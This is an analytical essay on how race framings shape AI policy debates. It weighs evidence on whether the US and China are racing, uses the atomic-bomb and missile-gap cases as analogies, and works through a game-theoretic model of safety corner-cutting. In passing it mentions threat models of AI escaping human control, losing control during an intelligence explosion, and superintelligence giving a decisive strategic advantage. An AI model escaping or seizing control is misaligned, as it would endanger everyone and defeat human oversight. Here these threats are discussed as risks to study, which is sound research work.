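# Race framings in debates about AI risk, and how they shape policy priorities

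## What a race framing is, and the four kinds used about AI

A race framing presents a situation as a contest of speed, with runners, a finish line and a result that depends on who or what arrives first. Two common examples in arguments about artificial intelligence are the claims that America must win the AI race and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, will arrive before the worst of climate change. Presidents, chief executives and safety researchers all use race framings, but they draw very different advice from them. Some want regulation removed so that their side can move faster, while others want the whole industry to slow down so that safety work can catch up.

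The advice is usually about priorities, which means dividing up scarce money, public attention and legislative time. A grant for flood defences cannot also pay for testing AI models. Legislative time may be the scarcest of the three, since a parliament that passes one large technology law in a session has to choose what the law is about. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to greet another tree. Four years ago, he writes, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. Someone who persuades a legislature that one thing will arrive before another has a large influence on what it works on.

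### How a frame works

"Frame" is a technical term in communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters picked out foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the source, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

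The race metaphor fills the same four slots. The problem is falling behind. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, starts from the premise that the country is racing for global dominance in AI. On that premise, the stagnation of American energy capacity since the 1970s is a disadvantage against China, which has built out its grid quickly. Someone else might discuss the same stagnation in terms of household bills or emissions. The cause is the rival's speed and whatever slows one's own side, so the plan's list of actions begins with removing red tape and "onerous regulation".

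A race framing also makes moral judgement easy. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that American officials have cast the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain. The judgement can also apply to people at home. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it, as quoted by Chitwood (2026) in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is ‘A Strong and Smart President’*. As a remedy, a country in a race can speed up or slow its rival down. The White House plan proposes both, with faster permits for American builders and tighter export controls on the chips that rivals need.

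Entman adds that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American elites argued about whether to attack Iraq immediately or try sanctions first and probably go to war later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not among the options, and anyone who proposed it was outside the bounds of acceptable discourse. Even a fierce debate can therefore take place entirely within one frame, as it does when people argue about *how* to win the AI race. "The AI race" has probably also become a standard term, and Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a speaker who avoids such a term risks sounding unserious or not being understood.

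A race framing may still be accurate. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. The distinction is useful because people can talk of a race where none exists, and rivals can race without using the word. A frame used in a speech also may not affect the audience, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

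### What the word "race" brings with it

People who describe AI development as a race disagree about who is competing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) instead describes a race among a handful of companies for market share and investors' cash. A government can bind every company within its borders at once but cannot legislate for a foreign rival, so regulation looks like the natural answer to a race among companies but a handicap in a race against China.

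Runners also share a track, so spectators can tell who is ahead, but AI has no single measure of progress. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen things in which a country might lead, including benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, energy and the ability to fit AI into institutions. The United States might own the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese systems run in more factories and hospitals. Published rankings do not settle which country is ahead. One index examined by Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, assumes a common measure by giving ten indicators equal weight, so that merely having a national AI strategy counts for as much as the share of the population using the internet.

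The finish line is even harder to identify. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is unusual in specifying one, and offers two possibilities. A country could win by owning the ecosystem everyone else builds on, through a model that anyone may download and modify, or by reaching superintelligence first. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. These are different races, and Leavy thinks China already leads in downloadable models. A finish line in the full sense would be a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Without such a lead, being ahead may mean only that an American company released the best model in September and a Chinese company will release a better one in October, to use Bauschard's example.

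A race framing also implies a prize, and therefore a loser. The White House plan, as quoted by Asia Times, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Developers are then judged by their speed, so a laboratory that holds back a model for three months of testing is seen as having lost three months, whatever the tests found.

The race metaphor leaves out outcomes that all the runners share, including some of the worst in this debate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Collapse is a large and lasting breakdown of social order and production, which need not involve extinction. If an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone, it makes no difference which country built it. Benefits can also be shared, since a cure discovered in Shanghai works in Chicago.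 The metaphor also leaves out dangers that grow with speed. A sprinter who runs faster does not put the spectators at risk, but developers who hurry may well make an accident more likely, and that accident could harm others as well as themselves.

Chatham House also objects that talk of a race leaves little room to ask whether anyone should be racing, and that it tends to turn ethical principles into a means of winning. The White House plan partly bears this out. It calls for investment in understanding, controlling and evaluating AI systems, but lists this under accelerating innovation. A race framing can include safety work, but the work has to be justified by how it helps to win.

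### Four kinds of race

Arguments about AI use at least four kinds of race framing, and winning means something different in each. The competitors need not be countries or companies.

In a *race between rivals*, the runners are countries or companies, and winning means getting or staying ahead of the others. Anthropic's paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, for example, argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, that they already have a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Export controls follow almost directly from this argument. Others use the same framing to support deregulation. *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (AFP, 2025) describes the White House plan as a low-regulation strategy that set aside environmental consequences.

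A *race between danger and remedy* is one in which a protection must be ready before a harm arrives. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a race between the growing power of AI models and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet strongly on the remedy, a reliable "brain scan" for AI models, within five to ten years. Speeding up the remedy or slowing down the danger would improve the odds, so this framing makes both research funding and slower AI development look natural. Amodei concedes that the contest is not all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability helps somewhat. When partial protection is useful, as with a diagnostic tool that catches only some faults, the image of a finish line overstates the harm of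 being late.

The *race between two dangers* framing ranks two threats by which will strike first, which makes it seem natural to move money and attention to that one. The forum essay *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points?* compares forecasts of AGI with the earliest dates for several climate tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system keeps changing and is hard to restore. The essay recommends a milder response, in which people who work on climate shift a little towards measures with near-term benefits, such as cooling centers, and stop calling climate change humanity's number one problem. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since the system must pass for human under two hours of questioning by an intelligent judge and then assemble a model car with robotic limbs. A looser definition would presumably bring the AGI date forward and might change which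 danger comes first.

The *rescue race* treats advanced AI as a way to prevent some other disaster. Winning means that AI arrives in time, and every delay harms people. Amodei gives a personal version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that his own father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. This framing favors developing AI faster, or at least removing obstacles to it. But AI can also worsen the disaster it is meant to prevent. In *Using energy-hungry AI to detect climate tipping points is a paradox*, Sathuluri and Tedesco (2025) call for AI systems that monitor the climate to operate within defined carbon budgets, because these systems add to emissions themselves.

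The second of the opening sentences, "AGI will arrive before the worst of climate change," is ambiguous. It can be a warning about a race between two dangers, which implies that AI safety should come first. It can also be a reassurance that describes a rescue race, which implies that the listener may relax about the climate or demand faster AI. The forum essay allows for both readings, since it says that AGI might be really dangerous, or powerful enough to lower the obstacles that climate change presents. It concludes from each that AI safety deserves priority, but someone who holds only the second belief could as easily conclude that AI companies deserve more electricity.

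### Older races

Race framings are older than the debate about AI. Just after the First World War, H. G. Wells wrote in *The Outline of History* (1920) that human history becomes more and more "a race between education and catastrophe". Wells used this race between danger and remedy to argue for schooling and world government. In the 1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described income inequality as the result of a race between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and education, which raises the supply. When technology pulls ahead, the pay gap between educated workers and others widens. Tinbergen's race compares two rates of growth and has no finish line, so education can trail for a decade and then catch up without permanent loss.

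The framing of AI as a race between rivals comes from the arms race. James Lewis of CEPA, an American think tank, traces the idea to the naval competition between Britain and its European rivals in the late nineteenth century, then to the rearmament of the 1930s and the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. Observers of those contests could at least count battleships or missiles. Lewis thinks the comparison with AI is misleading because AI is a software tool and most of the competition is between firms seeking profit, rather than states stockpiling weapons. The White House plan explicitly invokes the space race, which is a more flattering precedent. Unlike the AI race, the space race had a finish line that President Kennedy had announced in advance and that everyone could watch an astronaut cross. The Soviet Union suffered no other harm from losing the race to the Moon.

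### Sliding from one race to another

People often switch from one race framing to another within the same argument. *The Urgency of Interpretability* begins with a race to make interpretability work before our ignorance about AI models becomes dangerous. Later, Amodei turns to a race between countries. He recommends export controls on chips because democracies with a clear lead over China could "spend" part of it on making interpretability sounder while "still defeating our authoritarian adversaries". He also adds a race between companies by warning competitors that Anthropic intends to use interpretability for commercial advantage.

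The argument from one race to the other may be a good one, because a lead can provide extra time. But it assumes that the leader is willing to use up the lead and that the lead is long enough, and using the word "race" for both helps to hide these assumptions. Amodei hoped that export controls would secure a lead of one or two years. Suppose that very powerful AI had been due in 2027 and that the brain scan needed five years from 2025, the short end of his range. Using all of a two-year lead would have let the democracies wait only until 2029, a year before the scan was ready. Anthropic's own goal of having tools that reliably detect most problems in models by 2027 was more hopeful, and on that schedule the lead would hardly have been needed.

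*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, presents interpretability research, which is also proposed as a remedy for AI risk, as a way to secure American leadership in AI. This may be shrewd advocacy in Washington, but it changes the standard for judging the research. An interpretability method reduces risk most if every developer has it, including Chinese developers. A country racing against rivals, however, has reason to keep the method to itself and would not welcome a finding that called for a long delay.

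By September 2026 Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* uses nearly all of these framings: cures may come too late, risk prevention needs time to keep up, companies race to the bottom or the top, and pacing must not sacrifice the American lead. Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as something that might escape control when he discusses safety and as an obedient instrument of states when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because in the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions the alignment risks of Chinese projects (roughly, the risk that their systems will not do what their makers intend) before military domination. A more telling point is that, in Bauschard's summary of the plan, developers in democracies may slow down only by as much as they lead. The race between rivals therefore limits the time available in the race between danger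 and remedy. For example, safety work that needs three more years would get only one if the lead is one year.

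## Checking whether the rivals are racing

Under Amodei's proposal, developers in democracies may slow down only by as much as they lead, so how much they can slow down depends on how far ahead they are and on what China is trying to reach. Rivalry alone doesn't establish either, since countries can compete for decades without racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing by its motive. An actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) come mainly from the goal of developing faster so as to get there before others. Such an actor avoids any rule that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. A country that only wants good AI soon does not meet the definition.

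Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also hold that a race needs a clearly defined goal state. Governments watch each other's growth figures, but there is no "GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. A country that reaches an output of thirty trillion dollars ten years after its rival still has that output. The only goal state they can find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. If AI never gives anyone such an advantage, the losers can catch up, and losing is much less frightening.

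Anyone who hears that two countries are racing can therefore ask four questions.

1. Is there a defined finish line?
2. Does the first to cross it gain something that the second cannot?
3. Does each side intend to get there?
4. Can anyone measure who is ahead?

A race needs a finish line, a prize for coming first and at least two rivals who want it. Rivals can be racing even when no one can measure their positions, but any claim about how far ahead one of them is would then be a guess.

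### The German bomb and the missile gap

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists who had fled Hitler were worrying about a German atomic bomb. The worry was reasonable, because Germany had Werner Heisenberg, an army uranium project and the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the American project, warned that if Germany knew what the Americans knew, it could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due.

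The first country to build an atomic bomb during the war might end the war before its enemy had one, but only the United States was racing to do so. Early in 1942 the German army had concluded that nobody could build such a weapon in time to matter, and it handed most of the work back to civilian scientists, who pursued a reactor on a small budget. Germany's scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Nearly three years after the army's decision, in November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist with the American intelligence mission Alsos, read a German colleague's papers in Strasbourg and realised that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

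Compton based his estimate on the assumption that the Germans knew as much as the Americans, not on evidence of their progress, and then added the time needed to build a bomb. The Alsos mission, which could check what the Germans were doing, began work more than a year later. Its findings changed little, because by then the American project no longer depended on a German threat to keep going. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

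American fears of a "missile gap" began with the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which proved that Soviet rockets could carry a payload into orbit and so, presumably, a warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. After American satellites photographed the launch sites, the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961. The United States was ahead, and the true Soviet figure seems to have been in single digits.

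Missiles are easier to count than ideas, but American analysts couldn't count Soviet missiles until a satellite had flown over them. The analysts had also estimated how many missiles Soviet industry *could* build, and politicians read the figure as how many it *would* build. Soviet leaders did want missiles, but their first model was clumsy and slow to prepare for launch, so they built very few and waited for a better one. There was also no finish line, since no particular number of missiles would have ended the competition.

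People who doubt that there is an AI race often cite both cases, but two cases of exaggerated fear do not prove that fear is always exaggerated. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

### What the winner would keep

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that the AI race has a finish line. He expects AI systems to become good enough to do AI research themselves. A company could then run enormous numbers of them, each generation would build a better one, and this "intelligence explosion" would quickly lead to superintelligence. Using the same systems to develop weapons would give their owner a "decisive economic and military advantage", in words quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.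 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions some ways this might happen. A superintelligent system might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent.

Aschenbrenner's comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons some twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in about a hundred hours. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. At that rate, ten times the normal one, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, and a two-year lead would equal twenty. So the Gulf War comparison works if the leader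 is two years ahead, or if progress speeds up a good deal more than tenfold. Factories would also have to turn the new designs into weapons before the rival catches up.

The opposing view is that AI resembles electricity. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that it makes little sense to ask who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Inventors in several countries contributed, and the countries that came later still got electric light. He makes an exception for an AI takeoff so fast that a small lead becomes permanent, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind.

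*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its followers too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. But every competitor could now see that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. On this view, the United States could only win for good by using a temporary advantage to conquer China or permanently disable it. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who talk of winning should say so if that is what they mean.

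They admit that some leads last. A few firms have kept stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips out of rivals' reach for decades, because the know-how is held by factories and suppliers and is hard to copy from a paper. This exception matters more than they allow, since AI runs on those chips, and it makes electricity a poor comparison for that part of the industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a later essay from Alexander's blog, argues that the quality of a large model depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, so America's advantage in chips carries over to its models. It adds that clever methods spread quickly or get stolen, while a lead in hardware is harder to lose.

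Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson. They answer that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electric power will become the bottleneck, so rivals will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. Whether they are right depends on how capability grows. If it grows exponentially at the same rate on both sides and the follower starts six months late, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor for as long as the growth continues. That factor is two if capability doubles every six months and sixty-four if it doubles every month. If returns diminish, the ratio shrinks and the follower catches up.

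Even an intelligence explosion might not produce a winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability, where domination might require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. This is at least as plausible as what believers in a race seem to assume, which is that at some level an AI system beats every system below it, even one only a level down. The follower can also steal from the leader, since AI companies reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only the highest level can withstand a determined state. A desperate follower might also sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them. Finally, the leader has to control what it has built, and developers are especially likely to lose control during an explosion fast enough to open a wide gap.

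### What China is trying to reach

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, denies that America and China are in a race at all. His chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* examines the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance. It concludes that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He looked for signs of such a race in public rhetoric, investment and the concentration of resources, and did not find them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage arguing similarly that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the story has been used in lobbying, though its usefulness there does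 not make it false.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke examined China's side of the supposed race in The Wire China in 2025. Beijing's main programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI adopted across the economy, and the government has tried to supply computing power and data to small firms as well as large ones. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Most of the influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The distribution of computing power is perhaps the most telling evidence, because a state in a hurry to build AGI would presumably gather its scarce chips in a few places for very large training runs. Spreading them among thousands of firms is a better way to raise productivity.

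Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that talent still moves between countries and that many leading models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. One would expect a country in a race to guard both. Chinese companies were still giving away their best models in the summer of 2026. But giving models away is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because a country would also do this if it wanted everyone else to build on its technology, which is one of the two finish lines Leavy proposed.

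*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor, and that the government aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The plan also contains a clause on AGI, which Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab translates as an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and that was a safe reading in 2017. But Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new plan lists general-purpose models separately, so the term must mean something else here. Still, the plan only calls for exploring pathways to AGI, and its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but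 not convinced.

Several heads of Chinese companies sound more than curious about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than Silicon Valley does. Qian gives a longer list that includes the heads of Z.ai and MiniMax. Some of this is salesmanship. Z.ai's chief executive gave the interview that Qian quotes just before the company sold shares to the public. But by February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a "self-evolving closed loop" that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the American term for AI that builds better AI, so an analyst who searched only for that phrase would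 have missed both.

By late 2026, Chinese AI companies were discussing recursive self-improvement by name. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they are not yet aiming for the level of AI at which Aschenbrenner expects the decisive advantage.

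The rivals may also have different goals. Many of the Chinese scientists whom Qian surveys think that human-level intelligence needs a body. They plan to connect a model that understands images and language to a robot, have the robot act in the physical world, and use the results to train the model further. This loop is much slower than having software rewrite software. Qian suspects that circumstances have helped shape the theory, because a country with few chips and many factories has good reason to believe that robots are the way forward. The abundance of chips in the United States may likewise have helped shape Americans' belief that chips are the way forward.

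Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" needs qualifying, because Chinese writers talk about races too. Zhou Li's survey of the field, *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), describes an escalating contest between models and says that every major country is fighting for the commanding heights. Xi Jinping ordered China in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, a phrase quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But both statements use the language of industrial competition, and neither mentions superintelligence or a lead that would let China dominate everyone else. The idea of a race for those goals remains largely American.

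Recent diplomacy, if sincere, points in the same direction. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement has limits. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and that Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. In November, after another meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". That same week, an article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in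 such an authoritative outlet, though the article does not call for a slowdown.

Xi has also used metaphors for both cooperation and speed. The state broadcaster's *Xi Jinping Answers the Questions of the AI Age with Three Metaphors* (2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony, not one country's solo, but he has also called it a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Leaders choose such words for effect, as Khrushchev did with his remark about sausages, and a government could talk about cooperation while building in secret. Where a country puts its chips and money is harder to fake, and so far China has spread them widely.

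The American government's behaviour also only partly fits a race. Its stated goal is global dominance, and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But by the definition given earlier, a country that is racing tries to slow its competitors, and Rendall and colleagues observe that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Most of the spending on AI is private. Brookings puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats the companies' race and the superpowers' race as separate. The evidence for a race among companies is much stronger than the evidence for one between the superpowers.

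### Who is ahead, and by how much

Most of the experts who talked to VandeHei put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, though VandeHei adds that there is "no rock-solid way to measure it". Such estimates usually compare the dates when models reached the same score. If a Chinese model released in July matches a score that an American model reached in January, the gap is six months. A different test can give a different gap, or none. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came fourth overall in an independent comparison of 189 models but first in a test of writing code for web pages. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came first, ahead of the American models, in a test of one narrow skill, finding security flaws.

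What one counts also matters, as Bauschard's long list of possible leads suggests. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, America leads in computing power and models, while China is most likely to dominate applications. More than half of the industrial robots installed in 2024 went to China, and it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, according to an estimate that VandeHei cites.

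Spy satellites eventually settled the question of the missile gap. They would be of limited use for AI, because they can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and they find current assessments of what AI systems can do imprecise and often wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says there is evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress. It recommends that any American AGI project spend heavily on finding out the truth, a step the Manhattan Project took late. Qian's examples show that observers can also miss progress, because a laboratory may automate its own research and describe the work as something more routine.

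The narrow gap could result from a close race or from a market in which everyone copies everyone else, though people often cite it as proof of a race. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. As Arbel and Tokson recount, it alleges that they extracted more than 16 million exchanges from its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copying on that scale suggests some determination to keep up, but the companies might want to reach AGI before America or just to sell a cheaper chatbot. Meta also reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had built its reasoning model. If distillation works as well as Anthropic fears, it is also evidence against a lasting lead.

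### A race without a finish line

Stefka Schmid and colleagues take a middle position in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025). Like Lewis, they find "arms race" a poor description of AI development, and they propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. In their view, states compete over innovation across a whole economy because they expect technological leadership to bring wealth and influence.

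An innovation race fits the evidence about China better than either a sprint to superintelligence or no contest at all. It accounts for Xi's high ground, the Five-Year Plan's emphasis on AI in factories, and American alarm about both. It is not a race by the standard of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because, like a GDP race, it has no finish line. A country that pauses for a year could lose everything in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, but in an innovation race it loses roughly what a year's lead is worth in sales, standards and military equipment. That may be a lot, but the country can still make it up later.

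The verdicts on the four tests are therefore uneven:

- **Finish line.** There is none for AI in general. AGI does not supply one by itself, because the two countries mean different things by it and because reaching it need not end the competition. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line, but nobody knows what level of AI would provide it, or whether any level would.
- **A prize only for the first.** Unproven, and improbable while progress continues at anything like its present speed and ideas leak within months. It becomes a serious possibility if AI starts to improve itself explosively, if the leader can keep its methods secret and if it stays in control of what it builds. Aschenbrenner needs all three.
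- **Intent.** The leading American companies pass. The American government passes in its speeches and less clearly in its export policy. Some Chinese companies now pass too, at least for AGI, but the Chinese state does not on the public evidence up to November 2026. This is the verdict most likely to go out of date, and a sudden concentration of chips or an end to open weights would be good reasons to revise it.
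- **Measurement.** Observers can say roughly who leads on a given test in a given month. They cannot say who is ahead in the race as a whole, and a confident figure for the lead deserves about as much trust as the missile estimates of 1958.

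## What racing does to caution, and when it could still be justified

Nobody can say with confidence who is ahead in AI, and the Chinese government does not seem to be racing for AGI. Race thinking can still be dangerous, because governments and companies act on what they believe about their rivals. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh identify three kinds of danger. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. An actual race tempts competitors to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Finally, the winner may hold enormous power over everyone else, which is dangerous even if it was careful during the race.

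Each danger needs a different remedy. A treaty with inspectors might slow a real race, but if the race is imaginary, better information about the rival would help more. Neither would do much to restrain whoever wins.

### How talk can start a race

Suppose neither of two countries is racing. Politicians in the first then begin to say they must build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. Leaders of the second country, who had been content to put AI into factories, now have a reason to build it too. They gather their chips in a few places and tell their scientists to stop publishing. Analysts in the first country notice and correctly report that the second is racing, though it began doing so in response to what the first country's politicians said.

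Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how this loop starts. An us-versus-them framing wins government support for AI at home, but it also gives China an incentive to join the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country that races may convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible even when it is possible. At least on the public evidence, years of American race talk have not yet completed the loop by pushing Beijing into an all-out race.

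Race talk can also weaken caution at home, whatever the rival does. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the arms-race narrative itself creates new risks. These are arguments rather than measurements, but there is also some testimony. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces two journalists' account of their private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials worried about misinformation and job losses, but said they weighed every risk with the aim of keeping China from getting there first.

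### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of how a real race reduces caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 lowers its score by 0.8 and, if it still wins, runs a 20% risk of disaster.

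The maximum µ controls how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping a few tests won't change who wins, but if it is 0.1, the team that takes the most risk nearly always wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

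Suppose two teams have µ and enmity both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time, and the winner's AI works with probability *s*. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which adds 0.01 × *s* to its expected payoff. But its AI is also 0.01 less likely to work in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 0.5. At any higher level, each team gains by lowering its safety a little more, so they end up with a 50% risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 each, compared with 0.5 each if both had kept to complete safety.

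When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the size of its lead. Say the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the follower 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, so that the follower could overtake it only with a safety level below zero. This creates a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower could still win by dropping just below 0.3, but its payoff would be no better than the 0.3 it expects from letting the leader win.

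Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster for two teams with µ at 1 is as follows:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In general, the risk falls when skill matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. Extra teams usually raise it. For example, with an enmity of 1 and no information, five teams run a risk of 80%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

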